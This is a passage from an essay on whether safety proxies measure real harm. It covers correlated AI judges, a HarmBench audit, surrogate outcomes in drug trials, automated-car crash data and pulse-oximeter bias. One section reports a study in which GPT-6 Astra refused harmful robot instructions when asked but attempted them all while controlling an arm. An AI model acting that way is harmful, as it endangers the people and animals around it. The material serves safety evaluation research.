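The three leading models were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of a general set of comparisons, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Voting didn't help on the safety dataset, where the models averaged 71 per cent individually and their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time.

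Kohli asked nine judges whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they matched the majority 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, unanimity among these judges is much weaker evidence than unanimity among nine independent ones.

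Mixing different kinds of judge can make a panel's errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only .07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were also less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. Using a different technique does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that their errors were also correlated.

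Judges may also agree because they all see the same faulty evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses tests in which an AI system talks to simulated customers. If the simulation misrepresents how real customers speak, judges who read the transcripts can agree perfectly about a conversation that would not have happened with a real customer. Three judges who watch the same footage of a robot arm will all miss an injury outside the frame, and a system that can alter the footage can mislead all three.

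### An audit of HarmBench

HarmBench is a set of prompts that try to get a language model to do something harmful. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages each model's HarmBench results into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether this score could measure a single attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They chose HarmBench because its average pass rate was 67 per cent, while almost every model passed almost every item on the leaderboard's three other refusal tests.

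Stewart and colleagues analysed the responses of 81 models to 398 items. Of these items, 199 *standard* ones made a harmful request directly, 99 *contextual* ones placed it in a longer scenario, and 100 asked the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges had scored every response, and the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks.

If one attribute lies behind the score, it should be enough to predict which models pass which items. The usual way to test this is *item response theory*, which in its common form gives the probability of a pass as

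P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is how difficult the item is, and a is how sharply it separates models with high and low θ. This allows items to vary in difficulty without measuring different things. A version with several attributes gives each model several values of θ. Stewart and colleagues fitted many versions to 80 per cent of the responses and used them to predict the other 20 per cent. They repeated this with five different splits and measured the prediction error by log-loss, for which lower is better.

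| Attributes assumed | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One | .470 |
| One, with a minimum pass rate for each item | .322 |
| Two to ten, with no labels given in advance | about .28 |
| Three: standard, contextual and copyright | .258 |
| Seven, one for each subject, such as cybercrime | .255 |

The .470 makes a single attribute look worse than it should, since a simpler one-attribute model, in which all items discriminate equally, scored .330. The fair comparison is between .322 and .258, and the three-attribute model did better in every split. A separate check of the correlations between items also found more structure than one factor could explain.

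The copyright items account for much of the difference. In the three-attribute model, the standard and contextual factors correlate .785 with each other, but copyright correlates only .451 with standard and .603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that success on the copyright items depends mostly on what a model has memorised. A model that can't recall a song's lyrics will pass without refusing anything.

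They then removed the copyright items. Separating standard from contextual items still improved prediction in all five splits, but only from .293 to .278. They rightly don't take this as proof of two distinct attributes. The follow-up didn't include a minimum pass rate, which had helped the one-attribute model considerably on the full set. All the items also share a method, since the same two judges graded them, which could make the standard and contextual factors look more alike than they are.

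The audit's other test compares developers. If the score measures only refusal, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given item. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by their estimated tendency and compared pass rates within each band. Psychologists use this technique, called *differential item functioning*, to compare groups of people. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no difference between developers, and flagged only items with larger differences than the simulations produced.

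The first statistical method flagged 13 items, but only one when models were matched separately on standard, contextual and copyright items. A second method flagged 17 and 2. Comparing models with closed and openly available weights produced no flags, even though their average pass rates were 78 and 51 per cent. The test flags items that behave unusually among models with the same overall tendency, so a large gap in overall safety needn't produce any flags.

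The fall from 13 to one suggests that the differences between developers came largely from adding unlike items together. Two models can have the same total but differ on individual items, because one does well on copyright and the other on direct requests. But the fall doesn't prove that the developers' models are alike within each type of item. The estimates used for matching come from the same items being tested, so matching can hide a real difference. When Stewart and colleagues matched by subject instead, two cybercrime items still differed.

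They conclude that nobody should read HarmBench's single score on this leaderboard as a measure of one attribute, and that reporting the item types separately is safer. They don't claim to know how many attributes there are, or whether refusal causes the scores. The 81 models are a convenience sample, with none released after 2025, and many are closely related, so they provide less information than 81 unrelated models would. Stricter or looser grading might change the result, as might HarmBench's original scoring method, which the audit didn't use.

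### Asking a model and watching it act

HarmBench measures refusal from a model's written replies. Another method is to give the model control of something and watch what it does. If both measure the same attribute, their results should agree.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, compared the two using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a small robot arm. The three harmful instructions were to put vitamins in the children's snack bowl, chocolate on the cat's platter, and a knife in the toy basket. In the control loop, the model received camera images and the instruction, chose a movement, and repeated this until it finished or gave up. In five trials of each task, the model never refused. It attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other 11 failed because it had trouble handling the objects.

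Grover also gave the same model the images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It answered no all 15 times and named the danger each time. When the instruction was harmless, such as putting the knife on a cutting board, it answered yes all 15 times, so it wasn't refusing every instruction.

The logs suggest why the results differed. In the control loop, the model's recorded reasoning was mostly about grasping and moving, and it mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 steps. The model once noted that it should make sure no cats were around, but it never checked. Its instructions in the loop were to work towards the user's goal and give up only if the goal was impossible. Grover didn't test other versions of the loop, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Adding a reminder to act safely might have been enough to change the results.

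With 15 trials, the true refusal rate in the loop could be as high as 20 per cent, and the experiment covers only one model and one arm. But Grover cites a larger study, *RoboHarm*, in which the same model refused 2 of 100 harmful instructions while controlling a robot and carried out 60. In Zhu and colleagues' pill tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra refused every time, so controlling a robot doesn't always stop it from refusing. The task or the software around the model must matter too.

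Campbell and Fiske list three reasons why two measures of a trait may fail to agree: neither measures it, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. The last seems likely here. Recognising that an instruction is dangerous is a different ability from stopping because of it, and the question mainly tests recognition. The answers therefore poorly predict what the model does in the loop, but they still look promising as a safeguard. Grover proposes asking the question before the arm moves and stopping if the answer is no, which would have prevented all four completed harms.

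Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make a general argument against tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. In one such test, the model is a babysitter and has to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. To interpret its answer as evidence about a deployed agent, we have to assume that the answer carries over to the same model once it has tools, memory and software for taking actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt this for four reasons:

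- An agent gets a long stream of mixed information, in which nobody has pointed out the moral issue.
- It builds complicated actions out of small steps that may each look harmless, instead of picking from a list.
- It responds to what happens over time, whereas a questionnaire usually takes one answer.
- The surrounding software changes how the model reasons, for example by prompting it to plan.

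They also cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They question whether questionnaires are reliable, because small changes in wording can change a model's answers.

A measure doesn't have to resemble what it measures. Filling in a questionnaire about extraversion is nothing like being at a party, but psychologists can check whether the scores predict how people behave at one. The differences between a questionnaire and an agent's work are reasons to run that kind of check, but we can't infer the result from them. The experiments with chats and agents mostly show a difference in level, with models behaving worse as agents than their answers suggest. A questionnaire could still rank models correctly if they all behaved worse by a similar amount. A bad answer may also be informative even where a good one isn't, since a model that says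 it is fine to put a knife in a toy basket is unlikely to avoid doing it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede part of this. They call their evidence preliminary, accept that questionnaires may be valid for some narrow risks in chat, and suggest validating them by training some models to have a known dangerous tendency and checking whether the questionnaires detect it. So the reply succeeds against anyone who rules out questionnaires in advance, but it doesn't show that any existing questionnaire is valid. Ranking models correctly wouldn't be enough for most safety requirements either. If the requirement is that no knife goes into the toy basket, knowing which of two models would put one there less often is little help.

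Campbell and Fiske's matrix would suit this dispute. Researchers could take a few dozen models and measure how often each refuses harmful instructions and how often it refuses harmless ones, both on a questionnaire and in tasks where it acts as an agent. If the questionnaire measures a tendency that carries over to agents, models that refuse more harmful instructions on the questionnaire should also refuse more of them when acting. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between refusing harmful and harmless instructions on the questionnaire. If it were lower, the questionnaire would mostly be measuring how readily a model answers no to questions.

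## Testing a proxy against injuries that did occur

Hospitals, police forces and insurers keep records of injuries, so a company can check afterwards whether its proxy predicted them. Personality tests can't be checked this way, because there is no separate record of a person's personality. Many safety proxies are more like the blood pressure readings used in drug trials. Doctors want to know whether a drug keeps people alive, but deaths may be rare or take years, so trials often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure. Medical researchers call this a *surrogate outcome*, and they have worked out in some detail when it can be trusted.

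### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have premature heartbeats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, these beats were a risk factor for sudden death, but nobody knew whether treating them with drugs reduced the risk. The investigators randomly assigned patients to an active drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug suppressed their premature beats. By this surrogate measure, the treatment had already worked in everyone who entered the comparison.

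The table gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Journal Watch (1991) reports the totals.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving both drugs because of these deaths. Fainting and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in the two groups, so these milder problems did not signal the higher risk of death.

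Premature beats did predict death. But the drugs also affected survival through a mechanism that counting premature beats didn't capture, and the investigators could not identify that mechanism.

### When a surrogate can replace the true outcome

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. Something is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. In simplified form, the two main conditions are

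P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The first condition means that the surrogate helps predict the outcome. The second means that once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't improve the prediction, so the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Prentice states both conditions in terms of failure rates over time, with S as the patient's whole history on the surrogate, and excludes cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly. Premature beats met the first condition but failed the second. If they had met both, patients on the drugs should have died less often than those on placebo.

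A surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. In Prentice's example, records of how much people smoke may be a good surrogate for lung cancer when researchers compare educational programmes, which work by getting people to quit. The same records are useless for comparing drugs meant to prevent lung cancer regardless of how much people smoke.

The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a trial of breast cancer screening counts diagnoses of "advanced" cancer in place of deaths. If the definition of "advanced" is too narrow, some women will die of cancers that were never counted as advanced, and screening may change the number of those deaths. If it is too broad, it will include cancers of very different severity, and screening may shift women from more severe to milder cancers without changing the count. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this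 condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

In practice researchers often use a looser version, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* sets out as four conditions. The treatment must improve the true outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the two must correlate, and the treatment's effect on the true outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. The last condition is too easy to meet, because a small trial can have too few patients for the adjusted effect to reach significance.

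Later methods pool many trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe two levels at which a surrogate can perform well. At the patient level, people with better surrogate readings have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Anyone deciding about a new treatment mainly needs trial-level evidence, which also lets researchers calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which they can conclude that the true outcome also improves.

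For a robot or a car, the "treatment" is a design change. Cronbach and Meehl's network of correlations mostly concerns how people differ, whereas a company that uses a proxy to approve new software wants to know what happens when it changes the software. Surrogate outcomes are therefore the better model where injury records exist. They don't help with harms that nobody records, such as a loss of privacy or a fear of the machine, and for those the company still needs Cronbach and Meehl's approach.

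### Near-crashes

Crashes are rare enough that traffic researchers have long used near-crashes as surrogates. *HERMES* (2026) defines three common measures:

- *Time-to-collision* is the time left before two road users collide if both keep to their current paths and speeds. A car that is 20 metres behind a van and closing at 10 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds.
- *Post-encroachment time* is the interval between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. If a cyclist clears a crossing and a car reaches the same spot 1.2 seconds later, it is 1.2 seconds.
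- *Deceleration rate to avoid a crash* is the least braking that would prevent the collision. For the car behind the van it is 10²/(2 × 20), or 2.5 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

Each measure omits some danger. For example, two cars travelling three metres apart at the same speed on a motorway have no finite time-to-collision, though the rear car would hit the front car if the front car braked.

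Researchers agree that a very low time-to-collision is dangerous, but not on how low it has to be. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the correlation between such events and crashes varies with context, threshold and study design. It concludes that these measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Some researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to extrapolate from the closest near-crashes to actual crashes, but this relies on assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail that are hard to check.

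Hard braking is another candidate proxy. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) compares hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Junctions with more hard braking also had more crashes, and the link was strong for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. Eight junctions is a small sample. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), by researchers at Google, uses a much larger one. It compares police-reported crashes in California and Virginia, segment by road segment, with hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software. The analysis controls for road type, speeds, slope and nearby ramps.

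Studies like these can help a city decide which junction to rebuild, but they are the equivalent of patient-level evidence, and a carmaker needs the equivalent of trial-level evidence. Suppose a software change reduces hard braking by a third. Injuries should fall too if the car now detects hazards earlier, but they will rise if it now brakes too gently when a child runs out. Hard braking would fall equally in both cases, and no amount of data about junctions would distinguish between them.

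Studies of individual drivers come closer to what the carmaker needs. The 100-Car study put instruments in ordinary cars and recorded what happened before crashes and near-crashes. Both had similar contributing factors overall, but adding near-crashes to the crash data consistently made risky behaviour look less dangerous than it was. Using the same data, *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* reports a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which a driver ran into the vehicle ahead. Selection could produce this discrepancy, because a near-crash usually needs a driver who reacts in time, and a sample of near-crashes would therefore contain too few drivers who were looking at their phones. Researchers have since begun to grade near-crashes by severity, as in *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), which rates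 2,000 of them by hand.

An automated car has a different reaction time from a person and isn't distracted by a phone. It may pass a parked van at a distance that would be reckless for a human driver, or leave a generous gap and still fail to recognise a fallen motorcyclist. So even if we knew exactly how often human drivers' near-crashes become crashes, we couldn't assume the same rate for automated cars.

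### Disengagements and raw crash reports

For years, companies testing automated cars in California had to report *disengagements*, occasions when the automation stopped driving or a human test driver took over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is a mistake to rank companies by these reports, as journalists and investors could easily do. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and they interpret the reporting rules differently. The reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California describes them as records of each permit holder's activity, not as a comparison between companies.

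Disengagements also depend on the test driver. A cautious driver who takes over at the first doubt has more disengagements but fewer crashes than one who waits and risks an injury. Companies with the same number of disengagements can therefore have very different levels of danger, which violates Prentice's second condition. If one company keeps its routes and instructions the same, a sudden rise in disengagements would still be worth investigating.

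Crashes are closer to what people care about. Since 2021 the Standing General Order of NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Companies needn't report how far their vehicles drive, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by motor insurers, lists further problems in a letter to the regulator. It excluded 25 per cent of the separate incidents it examined because they happened off public roads, happened under manual control or involved no real crash. Of the rest, 78 per cent were milder than the crashes people typically report to the police.

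Signs of severity can mean different things for different fleets, so keeping only severe crashes is not an easy fix. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 2,450 incidents from the federal files. In 791 of them only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 the other party's vehicle was. Jang argues that damage can't explain the difference, because the automated vehicle is usually the one that gets hit, often while standing still. Operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely scratched. Reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' if any tow counts as severe, but none remain if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

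The forms can mislead researchers in similar ways. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver for a car with nobody controlling it, whereas its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" gets 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576, but some of the added cars may have had a person steering remotely.

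Empty cars complicate the comparison between driverless and human-driven cars. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Whether to adjust for this depends on the requirement. Empty cars are a real advantage if the requirement is that fewer people get hurt, but they are irrelevant to whether the car drives better than a person.

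### A driverless fleet compared with human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, voluntarily publishes its mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used that mileage to calculate a crash rate without relying on the company's own analysis. They read the written account of each incident from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. They judged 159 of 736 crashes across all operators to be reportable, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

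The human benchmark used police-reported crashes from state databases for the same areas and years, and mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. It left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. Collision Repair Mag reports that human drivers had 900,509 such crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo had 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 per cent lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which human drivers, at their overall rate, would have about two crashes.

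The main weakness is that the result depends on the coders' judgement. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 203 crashes, so the coders would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 reportable ones to cancel the difference. Jang reports police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes that the IIHS team judged not reportable, which comes to about 92 across all operators. Even if all 92 should have counted and all involved Waymo's driverless cars, the total would be 156, still below 203. The driverless cars' crash rate therefore looks lower than the human rate, but the estimate of a 68 per cent difference does not look secure.

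Other biases have the opposite effect. About half of human crashes go unreported, including many that drivers should have reported, so the true human rate is higher than 4.06. The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer crashes overall, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a taxi might want a stricter benchmark.

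Waymo's own *Safety Impact* page covers more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. The company built the benchmark from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported, and weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the page reports a 95 per cent reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 against an expected 58.

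Insurance claims provide a separate criterion, because claimants have their own reasons to report damage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Police reports and claims agree, so a fault in either set of records is a less likely explanation for the reductions. However, all these studies depend on Waymo's count of its own miles, so an error in that count would affect them all.

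On this evidence, Waymo's cars meet the requirement that fewer people get hurt than with human drivers, but not the requirement that nobody gets hurt. Their rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles amounts to about 180 such crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

### Accuracy and "never"

A proxy can also be very accurate yet fall well short of "never". Suppose a warehouse robot has a million interactions with people, of which 100 are harmful. An alarm goes off in 90 per cent of the harmful interactions (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent in 99.9 per cent of the harmless ones (its *specificity*).

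| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | about 1,000 |
| No alarm | 10 | about 998,900 |

The alarm is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but it misses ten harms, and only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. An alarm that never went off at all would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation is

(90 × 998,900 − 1,000 × 10) / √(1,090 × 100 × 999,900 × 998,910) ≈ 0.27

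A psychologist would call that weak, but how useful the alarm is depends on what it is used for. If each alarm makes the robot pause, about 1,090 pauses in a million interactions is a small burden for preventing up to 90 injuries. But anyone who takes the absence of an alarm as proof that nobody was hurt will be wrong ten times.

Raising the correlation is no solution, as two other alarms show.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Harms missed | False alarms | Correlation with harm |
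|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 0 | .71 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 10 | about 1,000 | .27 |
| 100% | 99% | 0 | about 10,000 | .10 |

A team that chose an alarm by correlation would pick the worst one for a "never" requirement, because the alarm with the highest correlation misses half of the injuries. The only alarm that misses none has the lowest correlation. The team should compare the alarms by the injuries they miss, and then decide how many false alarms it can tolerate.

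### How much testing shows that harm is rare

If a robot has done something n times without hurting anyone, the true rate of harm may still be above zero. Let p be the chance of harm each time. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

After 1,000 harmless interactions, we can be 95 per cent confident that harm occurs in fewer than 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. No finite number of trials brings the upper limit to zero, so counting alone cannot show that harm never occurs.

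RAND, an American research organisation, did this calculation for cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

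Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's lower figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million. RAND's benchmark also includes freeways. Waymo's miles come from many versions of the software, so pooling them assumes that no update made the car more dangerous.

Less severe events can be studied with far less driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, and that larger differences take fewer miles to establish. This makes it much easier to show that a system is bad. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. They estimated that it crashed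 about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

### Better evidence about rare harms

One way to get more from each mile is to test dangerous situations more often than they arise, then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*, and the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) Σ hᵢ × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where hᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, f is how often situation xᵢ occurs on real roads, and g is how often the tester chooses it. If a tester makes a sudden cut-in 10,000 times as common as it really is, each resulting crash counts for one ten-thousandth. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), a crash rate that would have taken 47 million miles of ordinary driving to estimate took about 4,000 simulated miles.

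The saving depends on knowing f, which is hardest to estimate for rare situations. A situation that the simulator can't produce adds nothing to the total, however many people it would injure. So a company also needs real-world injury records to check whether the simulated rate is about right.

Those records must not depend on the proxy. If the warehouse company investigates only interactions that set off the alarm, it will find 90 harms and calculate a sensitivity of 100 per cent. Reviewing random footage would hardly help, because the ten missed harms are spread over almost a million interactions that didn't set off the alarm. A sample of 10,000 would have about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Reports from first-aiders and workers would reveal them much sooner, provided that workers don't lose pay for reporting an injury.

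Staged tests can supply harmful events in larger numbers. By the rule of three, a company that wants to claim a sensitivity of at least 99.9 per cent has to stage about 3,000 harmful events with dummies and detect every one. The staged events also have to resemble real ones, because 3,000 repetitions of the same shove would provide very little evidence of whether the proxy detects harm to a worker who falls against the arm.

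Each software update raises Prentice's question again, because it may change how often a given reading goes with an injury. A company could treat each release as a trial and check whether the releases that improved the proxy most also reduced injuries most. This requires enough injuries per release to detect a difference, but companies use a proxy because injuries are scarce. Medical researchers get around this problem by pooling trials from many sources. Carmakers could do the same if they all reported mileage and crashes in one format, as IIHS recommends. Lin and colleagues also recommend that evaluators write down a comparison's assumptions in advance. Evaluators will need to recheck the link between the proxy and injuries most often if developers train the system on the proxy itself.

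For some hazards, a company can make the harm physically impossible instead of counting injuries. If a robot arm's motor is too weak to break a finger at any speed or angle, an engineer can confirm this with a force gauge and mechanical calculations, without needing three million injury-free shifts. The argument holds as long as nobody fits a stronger motor or attaches a blade.

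## Whether a reading means the same for different people and conditions

A proxy can predict injuries well on average and still work badly for some of the people it should protect. Suppose a warehouse robot's alarm goes off twice as often on the night shift as on the day shift. The night shift may be more dangerous, perhaps because people are tired. Or the two shifts may be equally dangerous, and the camera may be mistaking shadows for people at night. The company needs to know which it is to decide whether to change the work or the camera.

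Psychologists have a similar problem when one group scores lower on a test than another. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* credits the general definition to Mellenbergh, who also worked with Borsboom on the meaning of validity. In symbols,

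P(Y | Z, X) = P(Y | Z)

where Y is the reading, Z is the true state, and X is anything else that might matter, such as a person's age, the lighting or the site. The groups may still differ in Z. As *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* explains, X may be related to the true state, but it must not affect the readings in any other way.

The readings in a group depend on two things:

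P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | Z, X) × P(Z | X)

where the sum is over all possible true states. P(Z | X) is how common each state is in the group, so a difference there is a real difference in risk. P(Y | Z, X) is how the sensor responds to each state. Comparing alarm rates between shifts mixes the two, much as comparing tow rates did for automated and human-driven cars.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin absorbs red and infrared light differently when it carries oxygen, so the device shines both through the finger and calculates the saturation from the ratio of their absorption. Doctors can check the result by taking blood from an artery and analysing it in a co-oximeter.

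In 2020 researchers compared the two methods in American hospital patients, using pairs of measurements taken no more than ten minutes apart. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88 per cent when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96 per cent.

| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, on extra oxygen, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
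| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

A reassuring reading was therefore about three times as likely to be wrong in Black patients. This matters to a doctor who has only the reading, but it doesn't by itself show that the device responds differently to the two groups. An oximeter might give a reassuring reading to 10 per cent of patients with low oxygen and 50 per cent of the rest, whatever their race. If 5 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another have low oxygen, then 1.0 per cent of the reassuring readings in the first group and 3.4 per cent in the second come from patients with low oxygen. The device is invariant, but the ratio between the groups is about the same as at Michigan.

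The 2020 data also included a comparison that doesn't depend on how common low oxygen is. At Michigan, the chance that a patient with low oxygen had a lower reading than one without it was 84 per cent among Black patients and 89 per cent among White patients. That points to a difference in the readings themselves, although the gap could also arise if low oxygen was less severe among the Black patients.

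Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested invariance more directly by comparing patients at the same true saturation. They collected 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients in English intensive care units, using five oximeters that the health service had supplied for home use during the pandemic. They measured skin tone with an instrument because race is only a rough guide to how much light skin absorbs.

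At the same true saturation, oximeter readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. This difference had a large effect near the threshold at which patients should seek help. When the true saturation was 92 per cent or lower, the devices read above 94 per cent in 1.2 to 26.9 per cent of cases for light skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6 to 62.2 per cent for dark skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin. All five devices also read too low at high saturations, where the upward shift could make readings for dark skin more accurate. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on darker skin.

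The usual accuracy standard didn't reveal the problem. It uses the root mean square error,

A = √(bias² + spread²)

where bias is the average error and spread is the standard deviation of the errors. Squaring the bias removes its sign. Take a device that reads 0.75 points low for one group and 0.75 points high for another, with a spread of 2 points in both. A is 2.1 in each group. But if the true saturation is 92 per cent and the errors follow a bell curve, the device reads above 94 in about 8 per cent of cases in the first group and 27 per cent in the second.

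Several other studies have found the same problem. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found hidden low oxygen in 9.6 per cent of measurements from Black children and 5.8 per cent from White children. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* provides evidence about the cause from experiments on live pigs, in which pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found too few comparable studies to conclude that the missed cases lead to worse outcomes for one group than for another.

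*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on people whose breathing is interrupted during sleep. Of the interruptions detected from airflow, scoring based on oxygen readings identified roughly 20 per cent fewer in Black participants than in white participants. The oximeter may have missed drops in oxygen, or the same interruption may lower oxygen by different amounts in different people. Airflow shows breathing, not oxygen levels, so only blood samples could distinguish between these explanations.

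American regulators have been slow to act on this evidence. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended but did not require testing oximeters on a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that only a quarter of the public summaries for devices cleared since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends testing at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and comparing every reading with a co-oximeter. The current international standard requires only ten people. MedTech Dive notes that the draft excludes "general wellness" oximeters, including many sold in pharmacies and online.

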